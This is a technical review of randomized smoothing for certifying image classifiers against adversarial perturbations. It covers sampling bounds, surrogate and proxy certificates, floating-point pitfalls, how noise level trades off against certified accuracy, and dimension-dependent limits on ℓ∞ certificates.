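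He proves that no valid bound based on the vote count can do better, but the gain is small. At 100,000 samples and W = 0.5, the radius of a unanimous vote rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If W is below α, which happens once in a thousand runs, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. The definition of a confidence bound allows this, though it is hard to see how an operator would use such a certificate. The optimality proof also means that better statistical methods cannot remove the radius's slow growth with n.

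The second improvement saves much more time by stopping early. Often the question is only whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, and a few votes may settle it. Stopping early requires repeated checks, and with an ordinary confidence bound each check is another chance to be wrong. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving a bound after every sample, with all the bounds holding together with probability 1 − α.

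One construction updates the bound only when the number of samples reaches a power of two. The check at 2ᵏ samples uses α/(k(k+1)) of the allowed error probability α, and these shares add up to α. A target radius of σ requires a p_A of at least 0.841. If α is 0.001 and the first 64 votes agree, the check at 64 samples uses an error probability of 0.001/42 and gives a lower bound of 0.847, so sampling can stop after 64 votes instead of 100,000. An input whose p_A is close to the threshold still needs many samples, but this procedure can keep sampling, whereas a fixed-size test has already used all of its allowed error probability.

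In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, one of Voráček's confidence sequences took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, with practically the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (45.6% against 45.4%). Early stopping seems to save less when the aim is to certify the largest possible radius for an input. Park and colleagues tried a stopping rule for this purpose, inspired by Voráček's work, and it still used 7,281 of a possible 10,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image.

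### Replacing most of the samples

Other recent methods predict the result of the vote instead of running it. They are much faster, but none keeps the guarantee for each input.

Lin and colleagues run the network once, on the clean image, and treat it as linear around that image. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores, with a spread determined by the network's derivatives. A formula called the Laplace bridge then converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. They draw 100,000 such lists, which takes far less computation than running the network, and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability. They then use this count to compute the usual confidence bound. The method takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, and on the Raspberry Pi it reduces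 the time from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The confidence bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists. It does not cover the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real answers under noise, and drawing more lists would not reduce that difference. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian one when the spread of the scores is small, but they don't subtract the remaining error from the bound on p_A. Their result also leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. That error could be large, since a CIFAR-10 noise vector with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, while an entirely white image has a length of only 55.

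Lin and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt that Laplace-bridged smoothing produces valid certificates. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certifies 8.4% of images at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0, while Laplace-bridged smoothing reports 85.4% and 75.2%. Both sets of figures should describe the same kind of smoothed classifier. Direct sampling with 100,000 votes measures p_A to within about half a percentage point, so it is very unlikely to miss a large majority on three-quarters of the images. The new method most likely overestimates p_A. It estimates the radius quickly, but Lin and colleagues have not shown that the estimate is a valid certificate, either for each input or on average.

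Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from a clean image. To correct its predictions, they compare its top-class probability with a lower bound from real sampling for each image in a separate calibration set, and choose an offset δ large enough to cover most of the overestimates. A new image gets the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the surrogate's top-class probability, so a single run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 samples. Across four image datasets, the share of images with a correct label and a positive certified radius stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share from real sampling.

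This guarantee holds only on average over inputs that resemble the calibration set. In the main results, Park and colleagues allow a failure rate of 25%, so as many as a quarter of new inputs could have an overstated bound. They allow ordinary sampling the same rate in the comparison. A lower failure rate requires a larger offset δ, which lowers the maximum radius. Since q cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), so an offset of 0.05 would limit every radius to 1.64σ. The method may therefore suit small radii much better than large ones.

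The guarantee has a further gap when an attacker is present, because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier but the system returns the surrogate's answer. The two agree with high probability on ordinary inputs, but this agreement may not hold for an image that an attacker has altered. The proof does not rule out a small perturbation that changes the surrogate's answer.

Training the surrogate also takes computation, including 10,000 noisy runs for every training image. It saves computation overall only after certifying 50,000 to 100,000 inputs when compared with ordinary sampling, or about 200,000 on CIFAR-10 when compared with methods that stop early.

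Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, do cover altered inputs, though again only on average. They run the full certificate on just 200 to 500 calibration images. To give a new image a proxy certificate, they add noise to it once, run the network once, and approve the image if the score for the predicted label exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that on average at most 5% of future inputs are approved after an attack has changed their label. The label comes from a vote of 50 noisy copies, so each image takes 51 runs instead of 2,000.

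To allow for attacks, they reuse the half-space formula from the radius theorem, which limits how much a perturbation of length r can increase the false-approval rate. For the rate to stay within 5% under attack, it must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on clean calibration images. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.6% for a radius of 0.25, 0.4% for 0.5, and 0.08% for 0.75. The calibration rule also counts the unseen new input as a possible false approval, so with 500 calibration images the rate cannot go below 1/501, or 0.2%. No threshold can meet the 0.08% limit at radius 0.75.

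Their ImageNet results with σ = 0.5 show this limit and a growing loss on the way to it:

| Radius | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

Taking more samples during calibration extends the proxy to larger radii. With 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image and a larger network, the proxy accepted 38.9% of images at radius 0.75, where full smoothing certified 59.8%. Running the full certificate only on the images the proxy rejects recovers the lost coverage but saves less computation, with 829 runs per image at radius 0.14.

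The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, and the proxy approves only 29% of images at radius 0.5, so about one approval in six could be false without exceeding the limit. The measured rate was only 0.26% of all images. But Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed the limit in rare classes, and they assume that an attacker can't choose the clean images. An attacker who could choose them could search for one that the proxy wrongly approves, whereas CERTIFY's α holds for that image too. The proxy's weaker guarantee suits the uses they propose, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need a full certificate.

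### Rounding errors

The radius theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones, with finer spacing near zero. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 0.01 are 64 times more closely spaced than numbers near 0.99. Suppose a noisy pixel is near 0.01. If the clean pixel was 0, the noise was also near 0.01 and can have very fine final digits. If the clean pixel was 1, the noise was near −0.99, and the sum keeps that coarser spacing. A classifier that inspects the final digits can therefore often tell whether the clean pixel was 0 or 1. The proof assumes that the two noise distributions overlap smoothly, which rules this out.

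Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, used this effect to build false certificates. In their simplest example, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at distance 0.8. They extended the construction to CIFAR-10. They had to design classifiers that exploit the effect, and a normally trained network is unlikely to depend on final digits like this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any classifier. Their fix uses discrete noise that a computer can sample exactly, given a source of fair coin flips. It runs at about the same speed and matched the usual certificates on the standard classifiers they tested.

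## Why does certified accuracy fall as the radius grows?

A larger certified radius requires a more one-sided vote, and fewer images get one. Adding more noise relaxes this requirement, but it also obscures the image, which makes the vote less one-sided. Much of the decline in certified accuracy comes from this conflict. Some of it occurs because the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance over which the prediction actually stays the same.

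### The vote that each radius requires

Turning the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) around gives the top-class probability that a radius r requires:

p_A ≥ Φ(r/σ).

*RRISE* (2026) uses the same radius formula in its surrogate method, so the requirement has not changed since 2019. The table shows this requirement for σ = 0.25, along with the share of CIFAR-10 test images that Cohen and colleagues classified correctly and certified at that noise level.

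| Radius | Required p_A | Noisy copies that may disagree | CIFAR-10 images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.5 | fewer than 1 in 2 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 1 in 6 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 0.977 | 1 in 44 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.9987 | 1 in 740 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 0.99997 | 1 in 32,000 | 0% |

Each equal increase in radius shrinks the permitted disagreement by a larger factor, first 3, then 7, 17 and 43. Certified accuracy falls more evenly, by 16 to 19 percentage points for each of the first three steps, because the votes for many images are nearly unanimous. A quarter of the test images still have a certificate at radius 0.75, where only about 100 of the 100,000 votes can go to other classes.

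The sampling cap is 0.95 here, so all of these images lose their certificates before radius 1.0. Some of them might well keep their certificates at 1.0 with more samples, so this last drop doesn't measure the classifier's robustness.

### More noise, less signal

One remedy is to raise σ, which lowers the p_A needed to certify a given radius. A radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of 0.99997 at σ = 0.25, but only 0.977 at σ = 0.5 and 0.841 at σ = 1.0. The largest radius that sampling can certify also rises, to 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1.0.

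But more noise also lowers p_A, because it hides the features that distinguish one class from another. At σ = 1.0, the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate equals the whole range from black to white. An image with a p_A of 0.977 at σ = 0.25 has a certified radius of 0.5. Doubling the noise enlarges that radius only if p_A stays above 0.841, and shrinks it if p_A falls below that.

Networks trained only on clean images classify noisy ones very poorly. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, smoothed an ImageNet network trained without noise and measured its per-class accuracy. The median class had 78% accuracy with no smoothing, 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues explain that in high dimensions the distribution of noisy images hardly overlaps with that of clean ones, so training on clean images does not prepare a network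 to label noisy ones correctly.

They therefore train the base classifier on noisy copies of the training images. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Averaged over noisy copies, this loss is roughly a bound on the logarithm of p_A for the correct class, so reducing it tends to raise p_A. The training noise level should match the one used for prediction. In their tests, certified accuracy was lower when the two differed, and too little training noise seemed to be worse than too much.

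Training on noise cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed. Even when the base classifier was trained at the same noise level σ used for smoothing, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0.

### An example on a line

We can compute the losses exactly in one dimension. Suppose the base classifier returns class A for inputs between −1 and 1 and class B for all others. The input 0 is then at distance 1 from the nearest change of class.

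A noisy copy of 0 stays inside the interval with probability p_A = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, and p_A determines the certified radius. Here we can also compute the smoothed classifier's true radius, the distance the input can move before A's share of the noisy copies drops to one half.

| σ | p_A | Certified radius | True radius of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
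| 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 0.525 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none | none |

(These values assume that we know p_A exactly. With 100,000 samples, the cap would limit the certified radius at σ = 0.25 to 0.95.)

Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, the certified radius falls by half while the true radius barely changes, so nearly all of that loss comes from the bound increasingly underestimating the true radius. At higher noise levels the true radius shrinks too, falling to 0.48 by σ = 1.4. At about σ = 1.48, the smoothed classifier stops predicting class A for any input, because most noisy copies land outside the interval even when the input is at its centre.

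The bound is pessimistic here because it uses only the number of dissenting votes, not their location. At σ = 1.0, 32% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, half on each side. If the input moves right, more copies leave across the right end, but others come back in across the left end. The bound must also hold in the worst case, where all 32% lie on the side toward which the input moves.

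Class B shows the same effect in an extreme form. At σ = 1.5 it wins the vote at 0 by 0.505 to 0.495, which certifies a radius of only 0.02. But B's share of the vote is smallest at 0, where the most noisy copies land in the interval, so B wins everywhere and its true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues built their example of a constant answer with a tiny certificate this way.

In this example noise only does harm, and the best choice of σ is the smallest. Noise helps when the base classifier has small flaws near the input. Suppose it also returns B in a thin sliver between 0.10 and 0.12. An attacker can now change the base classifier's answer by moving the input just 0.1. The smoothed classifier has these certified radii:

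| σ | Share of noisy copies in the sliver | Share outside the interval | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 2.9% | 0.01% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.8% | 32% | 0.45 |

More noise spreads the copies out, so fewer of them land in the misclassified sliver, but more of them also leave the class's region. The best noise level is therefore large compared with the sliver but small compared with the class's region. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary networks have many such slivers close to real images, which would explain why smoothing can make a classifier more robust as well as measuring the robustness it already had.

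### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers, each with its own noise level, and certified 500 test images with each.

| Radius | Certified at σ = 0.25 | Certified at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 37% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
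| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The headline figures from this experiment are 49%, 37%, 19% and 12%, at radii 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Each is the best result among the three classifiers at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all four. Anyone who wants the 12% at radius 3.0 has to use σ = 1.0 and accept 44% accuracy on clean images instead of 67%, and 38% at radius 0.5 instead of 49%. (Random guessing would get 0.1%.)

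The summary table in the paper's introduction lists the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 57%. This must be a mistake, since the sampling cap for σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. In the appendix's detailed results, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is zero for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0, which has a clean accuracy of 44%.

The headline figures also show the two causes of the decline separately. Radius 0.5 at σ = 0.25, radius 1.0 at σ = 0.5 and radius 2.0 at σ = 1.0 all equal 2σ, so all three require a p_A of at least 0.977. Because the requirement is the same, the fall in certified accuracy from 49% to 37% to 19% comes from the increasing noise, which leaves fewer images with a correct and one-sided vote. Between radius 2.0 and radius 3.0, σ stays at 1.0 but the required p_A rises from 0.977 to 0.9987, which lowers certified accuracy from 19% to 12%.

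With only 500 images, each figure could be off by about four percentage points, far too little to explain a fall from 49% to 19%. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where the researchers certified the full test set. The share of images with a correct vote and a p_A of at least 0.841 was 61% at σ = 0.25, 43% at σ = 0.5 and 22% at σ = 1.0.

Heavier noise makes more of the smoothed classifier's answers wrong and the votes for its correct answers less one-sided. Among the ImageNet images it labelled correctly, 73% had a p_A of at least 0.977, the level needed for a radius of 2σ, at σ = 0.25, compared with 65% at σ = 0.5 and 43% at σ = 1.0. So even if clean accuracy had stayed at 67% under heavier noise, a smaller share of the correctly labelled images would have qualified for that radius.

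Choosing σ therefore means choosing which radii to favor. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still calls this trade-off fundamental, and reports that a fixed noise level cannot perform well at both small and large radii. It instead lets the noise level vary from one input to another.

### How far the answer holds beyond the certificate

In the interval example, the certified radius could be half the true radius or less. We cannot compute the true radius for a real network, but an attack can give an upper limit on it. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.8 that changes the smoothed classifier's prediction, the true radius is at most 0.8.

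Cohen and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that it classified correctly and certified at some radius R, they looked for a harmful perturbation of length up to 1.5R, then up to 2R. At each of 20 steps, the attack drew 1,000 noisy copies of the current image and moved the image in the direction that most increased the base network's average loss on them. The attack succeeded for 17% of the images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R.

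So for at least 53% of these images, the true radius is at most twice the certified one. The interval example at σ = 1.0 would be one of them, since its answer stays the same under every perturbation of 1.5 times its certified radius, but some perturbation of twice that radius changes it.

The other 47% are harder to interpret. Some of these images may be robust at 2R, and for others the search may have missed a successful perturbation. The researchers did not try to build the strongest possible attack, and they note that theirs had the wrong goal, since it tried to increase the average loss rather than make one rival class win the vote. The sampling cap adds a further gap for images with unanimous votes.

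We can use these results to estimate roughly how much certified accuracy a better bound could recover. If every true radius were twice the certified one, a perfect bound would raise the certified accuracy of the ImageNet classifier with σ = 1.0 from 19% to 33% at radius 2.0, and from 12% to 26% at radius 3.0. However, the factor of two is only an assumption, and the attack covered just one noise level.

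A better bound cannot raise certified accuracy above the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, because a certificate does not correct wrong predictions. Clean accuracy falls by 23 percentage points between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, to 44%. A better bound might still help indirectly, by certifying the same radius with less noise.

### Classes that shrink

Noise harms some classes much more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues trace this to the shape of the region where the base classifier returns a class. They prove that if the region fits inside a ball, strong enough noise shrinks it and even stronger noise makes it vanish. The interval from −1 to 1, for example, vanishes at σ = 1.48. The noise level at which this happens also depends on the number of dimensions.

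With many classes, increasing σ can remove a region's certificates well before it makes the predictions there wrong. With ten classes, the smoothed classifier could still predict the interval's class at its centre up to σ ≈ 8, if the noise samples that fall outside the interval were split evenly among the other nine classes. But the usual certificate, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), requires a majority, so it is lost at σ ≈ 1.48 regardless of how many classes there are.

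Regions that extend to infinity can also shrink. Suppose the input has two coordinates and the base classifier returns A when both are positive, so A's region is a quarter of the plane with its corner at the origin. For an input at (a, a), the share of noisy copies that fall in the region is Φ(a/σ)², which exceeds one half only if a is greater than 0.545σ. On the diagonal, smoothing therefore moves the boundary from the origin to (0.545σ, 0.545σ), and doubling σ doubles the distance it moves.

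Mohapatra and colleagues prove the same proportional retreat for cones in any number of dimensions. A half-space does not retreat, but regions only slightly narrower can. For CIFAR-10, strong enough noise shrinks any region that fits in a cone whose sides are up to 83° from its axis, compared with 90° for a half-space. Neighbouring classes gain the space that a class loses, so heavy noise favours classes with broad regions over those with compact ones.

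Their CIFAR-10 measurements show the effect on accuracy. They trained each base classifier with the same noise level that they later used for smoothing.

| σ | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
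| 2.0 | 5% | 53% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column is the mean radius over all images, with a misclassified image counted as zero. By this measure the best noise level is around 0.5 to 1.0, and more noise makes the classifier worse. The mean over correctly classified images alone keeps rising with noise and is highest at σ = 3.0, where the classifier labels only about 18% of the images correctly. That percentage is the mean over all images divided by the mean over correct ones.

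From the top of the table to the bottom, the noise level σ grows 25-fold but the mean radius of the correct images grows only about fivefold, so as a multiple of σ the radius falls from 2.8σ to 0.6σ. A radius of 0.6σ corresponds to a p_A of just 0.73.

Average accuracy hides differences between classes. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier labels a little under half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but in one of Mohapatra and colleagues' examples at this noise level, it recognised 68% of the ships and only 22% of the cats. Certified accuracy by class would be more useful to anyone who relies on such a classifier, especially if the compact classes are the ones that matter.

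Training on noisy images makes the classes less uneven. Without it, at σ = 0.5, more than three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes have zero accuracy while one has 98%, presumably because the network gives almost every noisy image the same label. Noisy training expands the compact classes more than the others, which offsets part of the shrinkage.

Training on more noisy copies of each image at a time helps only a little. The standard method uses one copy. Using ten raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68% at σ = 0.25, but only from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.0. Using 50 gave worse results than using one, and accuracy on the worst class fell to zero at σ = 0.5.

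There are also cases in which no amount of training can help. One example is a simplified data set of the kind that Mohapatra and colleagues analyse. Half of the data belong to class A and lie at a single point. Another 49% belong to class B and lie at a second point close by, and the last 1% also belong to B but lie far away. Without noise, a classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. If the noise is much wider than the gap between the two neighbouring points, their noisy copies overlap almost completely. Slightly more of these copies come from A than from B, so even the best possible classifier assigns nearly all of them to A. The smoothed classifier then gets every A right but recognises only the distant members of B, which make up 2% of that class.

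## Why do high-dimensional inputs make the guarantee weaker?

Dimension affects the guarantee in two ways, even though the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) does not contain d, the number of input coordinates. Geometrically, an attacker who can change every coordinate slightly can build a longer perturbation when there are more coordinates. Noise on more coordinates also moves an input further from where it started, so the base classifier may tolerate less noise on each one, depending on the data.

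### From Euclidean length to pixel changes

Changing each of the d coordinates by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers every perturbation that changes no coordinate by more than R/√d. The table applies both conversions, with ε set to 8 brightness levels out of 255, a common limit in studies of attacks.

| Images | Coordinates (d) | ℓ2 length of an 8-level change | Levels covered by an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 |
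|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.66 |

Covering a change of up to 8 levels in every pixel value of an ImageNet photograph would take a certified radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, the radius could be at most 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. At σ = 1.0, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had already fallen to 44%.

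The ℓ1 norm causes no such loss. A perturbation's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is also a certified ℓ1 radius of 1.0 in any number of dimensions.

### Could another kind of noise protect every pixel?

No choice of noise distribution can avoid the loss from dividing by √d. Several groups showed this within a year of Cohen and colleagues, who had suspected that some other distribution would suit the ℓ∞ norm better than Gaussian noise, which suits ℓ2.

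In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each coordinate. They measured perturbations by the ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the changes' absolute values, each raised to the power p. (This p is unrelated to the probability p_A.) They proved that for every p above 2 and a broad class of such distributions, the largest radius that the votes can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of coordinates. For ℓ∞, this is 1/√d.

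Let the noise on each coordinate be independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let the attacker add ε to every coordinate. Suppose the base classifier adds up all the coordinates and returns A if the total is below some threshold. The attack moves the total by εd, but the standard deviation of the summed noise is only σ√d, because independent draws partly cancel. The attack therefore shifts the total by ε√d/σ standard deviations, which grows with d.

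The one-sided Chebyshev inequality turns this into a limit. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and it allows at most a share 1/(1 + k²) to lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. The same limit applies below the mean. Before the attack, a share 1 − p_A of the totals lies above the threshold, so the threshold is at most √(p_A/(1 − p_A)) standard deviations above the mean. Once the attack has moved the mean to one standard deviation above the threshold, at most half of the totals remain below it, and A has lost its majority. No certificate based on p_A alone can therefore cover an ε larger than

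(σ/√d)(1 + √(p_A/(1 − p_A))).

For p_A = 0.977, this limit is 7.5σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.0σ/√d. Changing the noise distribution could therefore increase the certified radius by a factor of less than four at this p_A, however large d is. To certify a perturbation of 8 levels on an ImageNet photograph, Gaussian noise needs σ = 6.1, and any other independent noise needs σ of at least 1.6.

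The argument extends to the other norms because the same attack has ℓp length εd^(1/p). Multiplying the limit by d^(1/p) gives the rate in the theorem. At p = 2 the powers of d cancel, so the ℓ2 radius can stay a fixed multiple of σ.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the requirement that the noise be independent across coordinates. They ask for a guarantee at radius ε that holds for every base classifier whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than some gap Δ. For p above 2, they prove that the noise variance on at least 99% of the coordinates must then be at least of order

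ε²d^(1 − 2/p)(1 − Δ)/Δ².

For ℓ∞, the variance grows in proportion to d, so the standard deviation grows with √d.

The proof by Blum and colleagues starts from the fact that noisy copies of x must be hard to tell from noisy copies of x + v, for every allowed perturbation v. Otherwise, a base classifier could use the difference to lead by more than Δ at x and still lose at x + v. The noise must therefore be spread out along v on a scale comparable to v's length. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the longest perturbations change every coordinate by ε and have length ε√d. Blum and colleagues show that at least d/2 perturbations of this length are perpendicular to each other. The noise has to be wide in all of these directions at once, so by Pythagoras' theorem its total squared length must be of order ε²d², which gives an average variance of order ε²d per coordinate.

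The constant in Blum and colleagues' bound is loose. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8 pixel levels on an ImageNet photograph and a gap of 0.5, the bound requires a root-mean-square noise of only 0.61 per coordinate, while Gaussian noise needs σ = 18. But both requirements grow as √d, and Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

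Requiring large noise does not by itself rule out an accurate classifier, so Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) add a condition about accuracy in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must be able to tell their noisy copies apart to a fixed degree. Under this condition, and for a sufficiently small majority, they prove that the certified radius is at most of order 1/√d for ℓ∞ and at most a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The theorem holds even if the noise distribution changes from one input to the next.

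Yang and colleagues call the accuracy condition very mild, which is true for ℓ2, but it is stricter for ℓ∞. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the noise must leave that pixel readable. Few image classifiers need to read single pixels. Noise that hides single pixels but preserves larger shapes fails the condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

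Yang and colleagues name two possible ways around their result. One is to use more information than the vote shares, though the only such method they discuss was 100 times slower. The other is to make better use of having many classes, since their theorem is about two. However, existing certificates handle the top two classes separately, and the limit applies to those certificates as well.

### Which noise suits which norm

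Yang and colleagues also looked for the best noise for each norm. They compared distributions by their level sets, the surfaces of constant noise density, which are spheres for a Gaussian. When the top class wins the vote only narrowly, the best level sets have the shape that physicists call the Wulff crystal, which minimises a crystal's surface energy for a given volume. This shape is a sphere for the ℓ2 norm and a cube for ℓ1.

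The simplest noise with cubic level sets is uniform, with each coordinate drawn evenly from −b to b. Its ℓ1 radius is 2b(p_A − ½), which grows linearly with p_A and reaches b when the vote is unanimous. Uniform noise has σ = b/√3, so its radius is larger than the Gaussian one up to about 1.5σ and smaller at higher p_A. Finite sampling reduces the uniform radius very little, because the formula doesn't depend on the thin tails of a Gaussian.

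The earlier choice for ℓ1 was Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified more images at every radius that Yang and colleagues tested:

| ℓ1 radius | Laplace noise | Uniform noise | Uniform noise, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 48% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 39% |

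(Stability training penalises a network when its output changes under noise.) At radius 4.0, it added more than the change of noise did.

For ℓ2, none of the other spherical distributions tested beat the Gaussian. For ℓ∞, the ideal level set is a polytope too complicated to sample from, but a sphere approximates it well in high dimensions, so spherical noise certified more images than cubic noise. The Gaussian is optimal up to a constant factor.

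Later work on noise shapes has done little to change this. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies two families of distributions that generalise the Gaussian. It derives an exact radius for one of them, which converges to the ordinary Gaussian radius as d increases. Rostermundt and Anderson draw noise from a mixture of several Gaussians, and prove that the mixture has the same certified radius as the best ordinary Gaussian smoothing among its components.

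### A class shaped like a ball

For ℓ2, the theorems of Kumar et al., Blum et al. and Yang et al. allow a radius proportional to σ in any dimension d. This helps only if σ can stay fixed as d grows, which is impossible for some classes.

Suppose the input is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and the base classifier returns class A inside the ball and class B everywhere else. In one dimension, the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, where σ = 0.25 gave a certified radius of up to 0.95. Now let the dimension d be 150,528. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so the length is close to σ√d, or 388σ. It varies by only about 0.7σ from draw to draw, so nearly all the noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the centre. If σ is above about 0.0026, most of them fall outside the ball and the smoothed classifier returns B.

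At σ = 0.00256, nearly all of the 100,000 sampled copies land inside. The radius is then 3.81 × 0.00256, or less than 0.010, although the centre is 1 away from the nearest input of class B. The best radius for the same example in 3,072 dimensions is about 0.066.

Less noise does not help, because the sampling cap shrinks along with σ. Knowing p_A exactly would make a large difference:

| σ | Typical noise length | Largest certified radius, 100,000 samples | Certified radius, exact p_A | True radius of the smoothed classifier |
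|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00255 | 0.99 | 0.0097 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 0.00232 | 0.90 | 0.0088 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 0.00129 | 0.50 | 0.0049 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.00026 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

With exact probabilities, the certified radius approaches 1 as σ shrinks, just as it does on a line. The certificate is therefore lost only when high dimension and finite sampling combine, since finite sampling barely reduced the radius in one dimension. In the third row, roughly 1 in 10^52,750 noisy copies falls outside the ball, and no feasible number of samples could confirm a share that small.

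The last column shows a further loss because the bound is conservative. At σ = 0.00255, the input could move 0.14 before A lost the vote, ten times as far as the bound can certify even with the exact p_A. Certificates that use more than one vote share, such as the one in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), are designed to recover some of this difference.

With σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 194, yet the classifier trained at that noise level still labelled 57% of the images correctly. Unlike small balls, its class regions must therefore extend very far in most directions, even if an attacker can leave them with a small change in a few directions. A half-space is the extreme case, since its boundary is flat and its guarantee does not weaken as the dimension grows. Training on noisy images presumably makes the regions less like balls and more like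 half-spaces.

### A limit for Euclidean length

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, prove an ℓ2 limit that applies to any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Let L be the length for which a share p_A/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷) of the noise vectors are shorter than L. The certified radius is then below

5L/√d.

The frequent claim that the ℓ2 radius shrinks as 1/√d comes from this formula. It holds if L stays fixed. But with Gaussian noise of fixed σ, L grows as σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d and leaves a limit of about 5σ in any dimension. Wu and colleagues plot their bound for σ = 1/√d, which keeps the typical noise length at 1 and therefore makes the limit shrink as 1/√d. This choice also keeps the noise within the unit ball's scale in the example above. Whether σ has to shrink like this depends on the data and can't be determined from the theorem.

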